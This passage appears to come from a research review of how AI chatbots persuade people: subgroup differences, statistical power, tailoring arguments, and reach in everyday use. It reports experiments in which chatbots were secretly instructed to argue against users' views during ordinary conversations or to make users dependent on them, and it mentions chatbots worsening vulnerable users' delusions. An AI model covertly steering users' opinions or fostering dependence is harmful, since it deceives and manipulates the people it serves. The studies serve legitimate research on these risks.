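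The same problem arises in the eight-week field experiment on a universal basic income, where the chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed. Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation moved prior supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and prior opponents by 0.22. When the chatbot slipped arguments into everyday conversations, opponents moved more than supporters, by 0.057 compared with 0.022. If one group were more persuadable, it should have moved more both times. The researchers point out that the chatbot raised the topic more often when it was arguing for a basic income, as it did with opponents. When arguing against the policy, it tended to concede the benefits first. Opponents therefore received more arguments, and probably stronger ones. These comparisons were not planned in advance, and the effects of the hidden arguments are tiny, but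 the results show how people can appear to differ in persuadability because they heard different arguments.

### Which groups move more

Of the characteristics studied, trust in AI is most often associated with a larger persuasive effect. The table lists the main studies' findings on immediate effects.

| Study | Larger effect among | Smaller effect among | No reliable difference by |
|---|---|---|---|
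| Costello and colleagues, arguing against conspiracy theories | People who trust AI or institutions more | People for whom the theory is important | Gender, education, politics, religiosity |
| Costello and colleagues, arguing for or against conspiracy theories | People who trust AI more; women, mainly when the model argued against | Frequent AI users; slightly, the more educated | Politics, religiosity, race, age |
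| Lin and colleagues, Canadian election | People who trust AI more | None stood out as clearly | Initial candidate preference |
| Lin and colleagues, Polish election | None stood out as clearly | Older people | Initial candidate preference |

Both conspiracy studies and both election studies used causal forests, a method that searches many characteristics at once for combinations that go with larger or smaller effects. It readily finds patterns nobody had thought of, including accidental ones. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating the effects in people whose data they had not used in the search, but they still describe these results as exploratory. The link between trust in AI and the size of the effect deserves more confidence than the other results because it appeared in several separate samples. Age was linked to the size of the effect in Poland but not in the pooled conspiracy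 experiments of 2026.

In those pooled experiments, the gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. Frequent use of AI was associated with a gap 4.2 points narrower. If that holds elsewhere, the people who talk to chatbots most are somewhat harder to persuade than their exposure would suggest. Trust and use were not randomised, so these figures don't show that making people more sceptical of AI would protect them.

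The differences are sizeable, with a gap of 17.5 points in the quarter of participants the method ranked least movable and 39.1 in the quarter it ranked most movable. The topic mattered about as much as the person. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for theories about Area 51. Political outlook made no reliable difference, even though many conspiracy theories are political.

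Attachment to a belief reduces the effect without removing it. In the 2024 experiments, belief still fell by 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance, although the interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. For people who believe nearly every conspiracy theory, the evidence is less consistent. A direct comparison in the most conspiratorial tenth of participants gave an effect of 9.1 points, below the average. The causal forest gave a typical effect of 15.4 points for the most conspiratorial twentieth, which is about average or a little above. (All of these figures come from the data before the researchers' correction.)

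Across all the profiles that Costello and colleagues examined with the method in 2024, estimated effects ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, and they conclude that the conversation reduced belief in every subgroup. This supports the claim that groups move in the same direction, but it doesn't show that every person's belief fell, because each profile's figure is an average over the people who fit it.

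In their study comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. These figures measure AI's advantage over humans, so they don't show whether AI's own effect was similar across subgroups. For example, if AI moved one group by 20 points and humans moved it by 14, while AI moved another group by 10 points and humans moved it by 4, AI's advantage would be 6 points in both, even though the first group was twice as responsive to AI.

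AI's advantage clearly varied with how much people already agreed with the position and how much they knew about the issue. It was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 for people three-quarters of the way up, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move. It was slightly larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the kind of persuader. Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway, but this applies equally to both groups.

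Knowing a person's characteristics helps a persuader only if different arguments work best on different people. Someone who trusts AI may respond more to every argument, in which case tailoring the argument to that person would not make it more persuasive.

### Why differences are hard to detect

Many studies report no significant difference between groups, and this is often weak evidence that the groups are alike. According to a well-known rule of thumb, detecting a difference between two groups' effects takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains where the number comes from. ("Interaction" is the statistical term for such a difference.)

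Suppose an experiment has N people, half exposed to persuasion and half in a control group, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. Answers within each group have a standard deviation of σ.

1. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
2. The difference between the effect on women and the effect on men involves four groups of N/4. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large.
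3. Suppose the difference is half the size of the average effect. It is then half as large and measured with twice the error, so it stands out from the noise only a quarter as well.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

For example, suppose a conversation moves women by 12.5 points and men by 7.5, so the average effect is 10 and the difference is 5. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, an experiment with 196 people has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. An experiment would need 3,136 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

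With only 196 people, a study has about a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The estimated difference would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so small studies that do find a significant difference of this kind will overstate it more than threefold on average. A surprising subgroup result from a small experiment is therefore probably exaggerated, even when the difference is real.

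The factor of 16 depends on the assumption in step 3. If the effects were 15 and 5 points, the difference would be as large as the average effect, and detecting it would take only 4 times the sample. If one group moved by 20 points and the other not at all, the same sample would be enough to detect both the average effect and the difference. By the same formula, the factor rises from 16 to about 44 when one group makes up a tenth of the sample, and to about 400 when it makes up a hundredth. In the example, the last case would require some 79,000 participants, slightly more than the *Science* experiments had in total.

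Testing many characteristics can produce false positives. If 14 characteristics make no difference and the tests are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold for significance. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this in their comparison with expert persuaders, which makes their two positive results more credible. The four subgroups without a significant result are not necessarily exceptions, because they may have been too small to produce one.

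Differences between people in how long persuasion lasts are even harder to detect, because follow-ups have less statistical power. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether more of the change remained among people who followed election news closely, and found no clear evidence of this for candidate preference. Their point estimate was that someone who scored 50 points higher on the 100-point scale of attention to news would keep 15 percentage points less of the change, with an interval from about 50 percentage points less to 5 more. Only about a third of the change remained overall, so the test could have missed a very large difference. Of the five outcomes they tested, only Harris supporters' likelihood of voting showed a statistically significant link between attention to news and how much of the change remained, with more remaining among those who followed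 the news closely.

It therefore remains unknown whether the people whom AI moves most at first also revert soonest, as television viewers did in the older research.

### People the experiments leave out

Most of the evidence comes from adults who had signed up for paid online surveys. In both large British projects, participants had to be at least 18 and fluent in English, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a short test of writing or engagement. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters by email for their field experiment and included only those who had used the chatbot regularly for a month.

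Some of this selection may not matter much. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues recruited from a supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive and mostly take commercial surveys. The conversation still lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points. But even these respondents had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never opt into such conversations may respond differently.

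The experiments included no children. Some participants were probably in crisis or prone to delusions, but the researchers didn't identify them, so their responses were averaged with everyone else's. The experiments therefore don't show how susceptible any of these groups are. Their susceptibility may differ from the average for healthy adults, but they aren't necessarily easier to persuade of everything. Someone with a delusion, for example, might be very hard to argue out of it but very easy to encourage in it.

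These experiments are also badly designed to detect encouragement. They measure how far a belief changes, and a person who is already 98% sure that the neighbours are spying on her can become only 2 points more certain. The harm would be that she acts on the belief or stops listening to anyone who disagrees. The 2026 conspiracy experiments give a faint hint of how this could work. Participants half believed a theory, and they found a model that promoted it less adversarial, and its arguments stronger, than a model that argued against it. But these were ordinary adults in a single conversation, and a delusion may develop over months.

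Shen and colleagues studied something closer to everyday vulnerability. Their participants could choose the question "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", and in some conversations the model had a hidden aim of making the person more dependent on it. But choosing a question from a list doesn't mean that someone is lonely, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Randomly assigning people in a real crisis to a chatbot that tries to exploit them would be unethical. A more acceptable experiment would test a protective measure, for example by randomly assigning people to either the chatbot they would have used anyway or a version that encourages them to contact friends or a doctor.

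So far, much of what is known about vulnerable users comes from individual cases. Lawsuits and news reports describe people whose delusions or suicidal thoughts worsened during long exchanges with a chatbot. A full record of the conversation can show what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded, but it usually can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Estimating how often such harm occurs also requires knowing how many similar people used chatbots without being harmed.

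Reassuring experiments also don't show that serious harm is absent, because large effects on a few people barely change an average. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. Shen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so this would mean more than 70,000 people. The *Science* experiments had 42,357 participants and would have included about four such people, assuming they took surveys at all. Even if each of the four had moved by the full 100 points, the average effect would have risen by about a hundredth of a point.

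## Whether tailoring arguments to the person makes them more persuasive

Tailoring an argument to a person helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Some people fear that AI is far more persuasive than any leaflet or advertisement because a chatbot can learn a person's age, politics, personality and worries, then write an argument for that person alone.

### When tailoring can help

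Suppose the campaign for housing on the disused railway yard has two messages, and the town has equal numbers of renters and homeowners. Message A moves renters by 6 points and homeowners by 4, and message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone moves opinion by 5 points on average. Sending A to renters and B to homeowners moves both groups by 6, so tailoring adds one point.

Now suppose that A moves renters by 10 points and homeowners by 2, while B moves renters by 8 and homeowners by 1. Renters are much easier to persuade, but A is the better message for both groups. Knowing who rents could help the campaign decide whom to contact, but it wouldn't help it choose between the messages.

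In symbols, if τₘ(i) is the effect of message m on person i, the most that tailoring can add is:

gain = average over people of [maxₘ τₘ(i)] − maxₘ [average over people of τₘ(i)]

The first term is the effect when each person receives the message that works best on them. The second is the effect when everyone receives the single message with the highest average effect. If one message is best for everybody, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

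Researchers can get very different gains from the same messages, depending on what they compare tailoring with. Suppose A moves renters by 7 and homeowners by 4, while B moves them by 3 and 5:

| What the campaign sends | Average effect | Gain from perfect tailoring over this |
|---|---|---|
| The right message to each group | 6.0 | – |
| The best single message (A) to everyone | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| A message picked at random | 4.75 | 1.25 |
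| The wrong message to each group | 3.5 | 2.5 |

For a campaign, the most important comparison is with the best single message, because the campaign could send everyone that message instead of tailoring. If the campaign has to guess who rents, tailoring can do worse than sending A to everyone. In this example, tailoring does better only if more than 80% of the guesses are right.

This assumes that the campaign has to choose one message. A thirty-second advertisement may have room for only one argument, but a chatbot that makes dozens of claims can include both, and each person can pick out the one that matters to them. Tailoring may therefore add less to long, information-dense conversations.

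### Tailoring to demographics and personality

The oldest kind of tailoring uses facts that a campaign can buy or look up, such as age and party. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) compared tailored political advertisements with the single advertisement expected to work best across the whole population. Tailoring to one characteristic could be 70% more effective, according to MIT News. If the single advertisement had a 2-point effect, tailoring would add 1.4 points. Tailoring to additional characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. One likely reason is that each added characteristic divides people into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell which message is best for each.

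Language models removed the need to write tailored messages by hand. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's demographic and political characteristics. Participants read a message tailored to their own characteristics, one tailored to the wrong characteristics, or the best untargeted message. The correctly tailored messages were not detectably more persuasive than the untargeted one. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one way of prompting it, and that better methods might find a benefit.

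*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on either immigration or the teaching of controversial topics in schools. To write the tailored message, GPT-4 was given the participant's age, religion, income, occupation, party and other details, and told not to mention them openly. Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than a generic one. A six-turn conversation, in which GPT-4 had the same details and could respond to what people wrote, also did no better than the generic message.

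These experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from tailoring. The tailored messages may also have been too similar. When GPT-4o summarised each text's core argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly across conditions. Argyle and colleagues count this as a strength because it means the conditions differed in presentation while the content stayed much the same. But if the messages make nearly the same argument, there is little to gain from matching them to people. The experiments mainly tested whether it helps to present the same argument differently to different people.

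Testing whether personal information makes a model more persuasive requires comparing the same model with and without it. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a better-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), found that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. This seems to suggest that tailoring helps, but a win over humans cannot show that by itself, because AI models have since beaten even champion debaters without a personal profile.

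Personality is harder to observe than age or party, but people reveal some of it in questionnaires and in their writing. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's psychological profiles, including their personality and ideology. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the matched messages significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones, and that they also had significantly more influence on measures such as willingness to pay or donate.

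Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested political advertisements matched to personality in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). In four studies, they found a consistent but small benefit. They estimate that if 100,000 people saw a perfectly matched advertisement instead of one with a typical mismatch, 2,490 more would be "persuaded", meaning that they would rate the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. They would not necessarily change their vote, or even their opinion of the policy.

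Telling people that a message is tailored to them doesn't seem to cancel its persuasive advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political advertisements in three studies and found that the matched advertisements kept their advantage.

### Tailoring to what people say

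Two 40-year-old teachers who vote for the same party can oppose a housing scheme for unrelated reasons, one because of traffic and the other because it threatens a rare newt. A persuader can't tell from their demographics which objection to answer, but can find out by asking them.

In the 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models this kind of information. They used three methods:

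- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they trained models on conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- In the second and third, they gave the same details to the model that picked the most promising of several draft replies.

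Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across the three methods (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average gain was less than a twentieth of a typical conversation's effect, and much smaller than the gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's core moral values, which is also a form of tailoring, made it less persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

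The 0.43-point gain is the benefit of giving the model information about the person before the conversation starts. It doesn't include the benefit of responding to objections during the conversation, because the "unpersonalised" models could also do that if people raised their concerns, even in the first message.

It is much less clear how much more persuasive AI becomes by responding to what a person says. Conversations persuaded people more than a short written message in the same experiments, but conversations are also longer and contain more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation. A cleaner test would give each participant a reply to either their own reasons or another participant's, with the same length and number of facts in both cases.

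Velez, Liu and Clifford come close to this design in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025). They wanted to explain why fact-checking corrections reliably change people's beliefs but hardly change their attitudes. One possible reason is that the corrected beliefs often don't matter much to those attitudes. A language model asked participants about an issue they cared deeply about and the belief they described as central to their position (their "focal belief"). Participants then received, at random, a counterargument to that belief, a counterargument to another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo.

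Both counterarguments weakened the belief they addressed, but the one aimed at the focal belief changed the attitude more. In the housing example, someone who opposes the scheme because of the newts might accept that it won't worsen traffic and still oppose it.

This is good evidence that people differ in which argument moves them, as they must for tailoring to work. It doesn't show how much more persuasive tailored messages would be than the best general message. The comparison argument addressed a belief that people had not brought up, so it was probably weaker than a well-chosen general argument. And if most opponents of the scheme mention newts, one message about newts would work nearly as well as thousands of individual ones.

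*Issue-Based Microtargeting*, a working paper by Liu and Velez, made a more direct comparison and found the largest gain of any of these studies. It tested AI-generated audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election. Advertisements about the issue that each participant had named as important raised support for the candidate by over 10 percentage points more than a generic advertisement about affordability, which had been among the top performers in the 2024 campaign. Tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects.

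Here, though, tailoring changed the advertisement's subject as well as its arguments. A voter who cares most about health care has a reason to prefer a candidate who talks about it, especially a fictional candidate the voter knows little else about. A real candidate already has a record and can't credibly claim that every issue is their top priority. A chatbot arguing for one policy has even less freedom, since it can choose among reasons for the policy but can't switch to a more popular subject.

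Challenging people's deepest convictions can also backfire. In a 2025 experiment that Liu co-authored, GPT-3 wrote counterarguments to participants' core political positions. Vitriolic arguments made participants more entrenched, but milder ones did not.

Personal information can even make a model shift towards the person's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement or debate a controversial topic with a standard or a personalised chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbots moved noticeably towards the participants' positions. Personalisation increased both shifts. With fewer than 100 people per condition on average, the study provides little evidence about persuasive effects, but a model that adapts too readily may end up agreeing with the person it was meant to persuade.

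### Why the results differ

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. Much of the conflict comes from researchers comparing and measuring different things.

| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, as reported by MIT News | One characteristic, such as party | Best single advertisement | Policy support | Up to 70% |
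| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | Demographics and politics | Best untargeted message | Policy attitude | Not detectable |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Policy attitude | Not detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial view and reasons, sometimes also demographics and politics | Untailored conversation | Policy attitude | 0.43 points |
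| Matz and colleagues, as described by Akbulut and colleagues | Personality, ideology | Unmatched message | Rated persuasiveness, willingness to pay or donate | Significant |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Personality | Less well-matched advertisement | Rated persuasiveness | Small |
| *When Information Affects Attitudes* | Belief behind the attitude | Argument against a less central belief | Attitude | Larger change |
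| Liu and Velez | Most important issue | Top-performing generic advertisement | Choice of hypothetical candidate | Over 10 points |

Tailoring looks more effective when it is compared with a weak alternative. Harukawa (2021) reports that showing each voter the advertisement predicted to work best on them reduced intention to vote for Joe Biden by 7.1 percentage points more than a randomly chosen advertisement did. Some of that gain may have come from avoiding bad advertisements, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about individual voters.

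Comparing a well-matched message with a badly matched one exaggerates the benefit of tailoring even more. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals that were accurately personalised, falsely personalised or generic. The falsely personalised appeals did worst in both studies, but the accurately personalised ones beat the generic appeal in only one. Personalising with poor data could therefore be less persuasive than not personalising at all.

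The outcome a study measures matters because people can find a message more convincing without changing their minds. An extravert may enjoy a lively advertisement and rate it as persuasive, but keep the same opinion. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

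Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Tappin and colleagues found gains over a strong general message, as did Liu and Velez, and both studies measured support for a policy or candidate. The most important factor seems to be whether information about the person leads the persuader to make a substantially different argument. Knowing someone's party can do this when the two sides care about different consequences of a policy, and knowing the person's own priorities or reasons does it more directly. Knowing their age and where they live usually doesn't change the argument much.

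### Does tailored persuasion last longer?

If tailoring an argument to people's concerns makes them think harder about it, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the resulting attitude change will fade more slowly.

The focal-belief experiments provide the most direct evidence. Attitude change was more durable after a counterargument to the focal belief than after one to the less central belief. The follow-up came after one week according to the 2025 preprint, but ten days according to the abstract of the journal version on Liu's website. Either interval is too short to predict how much of the change would remain after months.

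Two experiments described earlier followed participants for longer after tailored conversations. The conspiracy conversations responded to people's own reasons, and their effect lasted two months, but the experiment had no untailored version for comparison. In Corbett's study of psychology misconceptions, the personalised conversation still worked better than the textbook passage after two months, but the two also differed in format, so tailoring may not explain the difference.

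No study appears to have measured whether the effect of a tailored argument lasts longer than that of the best general one. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised personalisation in an experiment that they followed up a month later, but the article reports the one-month effect only for all GPT-4o conversations combined. Comparing the personalised conversations with the others would probably not answer the question, because any remaining difference would likely be too small to detect. If 40% of a 0.43-point advantage remained, it would be 0.17 points, while the one-month estimates had margins of error of about a point.

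### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Experiments with a single conversation may miss another effect of personalisation. People might gradually come to trust a chatbot that remembers them, and then accept more of what it tells them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for signs of this in a study published in September 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a chatbot, and 992 people completed the study. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking for advice about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. The first version had no memory of earlier sessions, the second received summaries of them, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and habits. Participants rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the first.

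Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and more useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these changes. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

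Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, willingness was about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations lower in both personalised groups than in the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day, the version with memory had nothing to remember and differed only in its instructions on how to personalise, so at least in that group, the instructions must have put people off. Willingness rose in all groups over the following days, and the group with questionnaire profiles closed roughly half of its gap with the group without personalisation.

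At the end, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but the difference could easily be chance, because this was one of many exploratory comparisons that were not corrected for multiple tests.

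These results are evidence against the idea that a few days of personalisation make people much more compliant. They provide little evidence about persuasion, because the chatbots weren't trying to change anyone's opinion and nobody measured attitudes on an unrelated issue. Akbulut and colleagues also designed the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. The 0.43-point gain in the *Science* experiments is much smaller, at less than 0.02 standard deviations if answers about policies have a standard deviation of 25 points. The study ended on the fifth day, so we don't know whether the differences between the groups would have persisted or grown.

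It did find that personalisation might increase with repeated use. In the conversation logs, people disclosed more about themselves with each session, and the number of disclosures rose fastest when the chatbot had a memory. Those participants didn't report feeling that they had shared more, however. This result was exploratory too. If it holds up, people who use a chatbot with a memory for months will tell it far more about their reasons and priorities than any questionnaire in these experiments collected.

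## How often AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use, and whether it accumulates

A chatbot can change someone's mind about a policy only if the policy comes up. In most experiments, it came up because researchers paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, people mostly ask chatbots about other things.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, and then has to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to chatbots. In its simplest form:

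average effect on a population = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in a hundred has it, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. An experiment in which everybody has the conversation measures how far it moves them, but not how many people would have it in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with about 10,000 Americans in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. This moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved opinion almost as much, by 0.35 points at first and 0.20 later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign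 advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later tested seven models and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues tried to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering people no payment and then offering $1. They also worked out what conversations cost on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

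| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |

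The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would work as well outside a survey as inside one, while an advertisement would keep 1% of its survey effect. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts. The median expert expected 14%, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures.

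Their finding about scale is better supported. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign would soon run out of people to pay.

### How often politics comes up

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it, so their exposure to AI persuasion depends on what they talk about. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. According to the figures Velez and colleagues quote, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in about 5.75%.

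These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation is larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.51% chance of being about elections, about a third of such users would have at least one about elections in that time. The true figure is probably lower, because people who follow politics will have many of these conversations and others will have none. People who follow politics also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

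### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company doesn't wait for users to raise a subject. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. In the end, 3,160 people who had used it for four weeks entered the experiment. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

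- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people, the control group, had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income as part of the final survey.

The secret instructions told the model to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. When it saw an opening, it was supposed to explain what a basic income is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it was not supposed to raise the subject. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday questions about work and money give the model chances to bring it up. Conversations with such questions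 made up 4.5% of the platform's total, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered the topic at least once, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

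Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 SD (interval from just below zero to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was only narrowly significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effect was 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7). The single overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, about ten times the eight-week effect.

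The models could persuade people about a basic income. In a test on Prolific before the launch, one open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Both effects are larger than the 0.36 SD among voters recruited by email. This may mean that regular survey-takers are easier to persuade than other people, but the two tests could also have differed in other ways.

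### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

The 0.034 SD effect is an intent-to-treat estimate, meaning it averages over everyone in the stealth group, including the 40% who never encountered the topic. It is the right figure for estimating what a company would achieve across all its users, but it doesn't show how strongly the hidden arguments affected the people who read them.

Comparing those people with the rest of the group would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about money may have different views on a basic income to begin with. Velez and colleagues instead divided the intent-to-treat effect by how much the secret instructions increased exposure. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. (That is less than 60 mainly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned a basic income without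 arguing the assigned side.)

effect on those exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. It assumes that the instructions changed opinions only through these conversations. If neutral mentions also had some effect, 0.068 is a little too high.

So incomplete exposure explains a factor of about two, and the overt conversation still had five times the effect that the hidden arguments had on people who received them. But the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes of the conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about a basic income six weeks before the survey, so some of the difference must be decay.

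To look into this, Velez and colleagues identified people who, shortly before the final survey, had talked about something that offered an opening for the topic. They could do this in all three groups because participants' own questions created the openings.

| Last opening before the final survey | Intent-to-treat effect | Effect on those exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.122 SD | Not reported |
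| Within 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| Everyone | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |

The effect is larger when the opening was more recent, as expected if it fades. If the fresh effect is 0.14 SD, the tenfold difference is the product of a factor of 2 for incomplete exposure, a factor of 2 for decay, and a factor of 2.6 for everything else. In absolute terms, decay accounts for about a quarter of the 0.29 SD gap between the overt effect and the effect on those exposed.

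That quarter is very uncertain. The 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the same calculation could give anything from none of the gap to well over half of it. The researchers also did this analysis after seeing the data, and the people in the upper rows were not a random selection. Someone who asked about money yesterday probably asks about it often and may have read more of the hidden arguments in total, which would make decay look more important than it was. But some of the effect can fade within a day, which would make decay look less important.

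Before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter experiment on the same platform, paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. About 60% of that effect (0.10 SD) remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the estimate was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero.

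If the hidden arguments about a basic income had also kept 60% of their effect, the original effect on those exposed would have been 0.11 SD. If they had kept only 40%, as the political conversations did after a month, it would have been 0.17 SD, still less than half of 0.36. Decay could explain the whole gap only if exposed people had lost about four-fifths of the effect by the final survey, but almost half of them had first encountered the topic in the last three weeks or so.

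The most likely explanation for the rest is that the hidden arguments were weak. The sentences about a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt chat, and people saw them while trying to do something else. A passing remark in an answer about a household budget gives people little reason to reconsider their view of a basic income.

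The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, which means that how long the overt effect lasted in this sample is also unknown.

### Whether repeated persuasion adds up

A single conversation that fades may not matter much if the next one comes before it has faded. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of whatever has built up carries over to the following month:

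| Conversation | Effect just after it | Effect just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| Third | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| Sixth | 16.6 | 6.6 |
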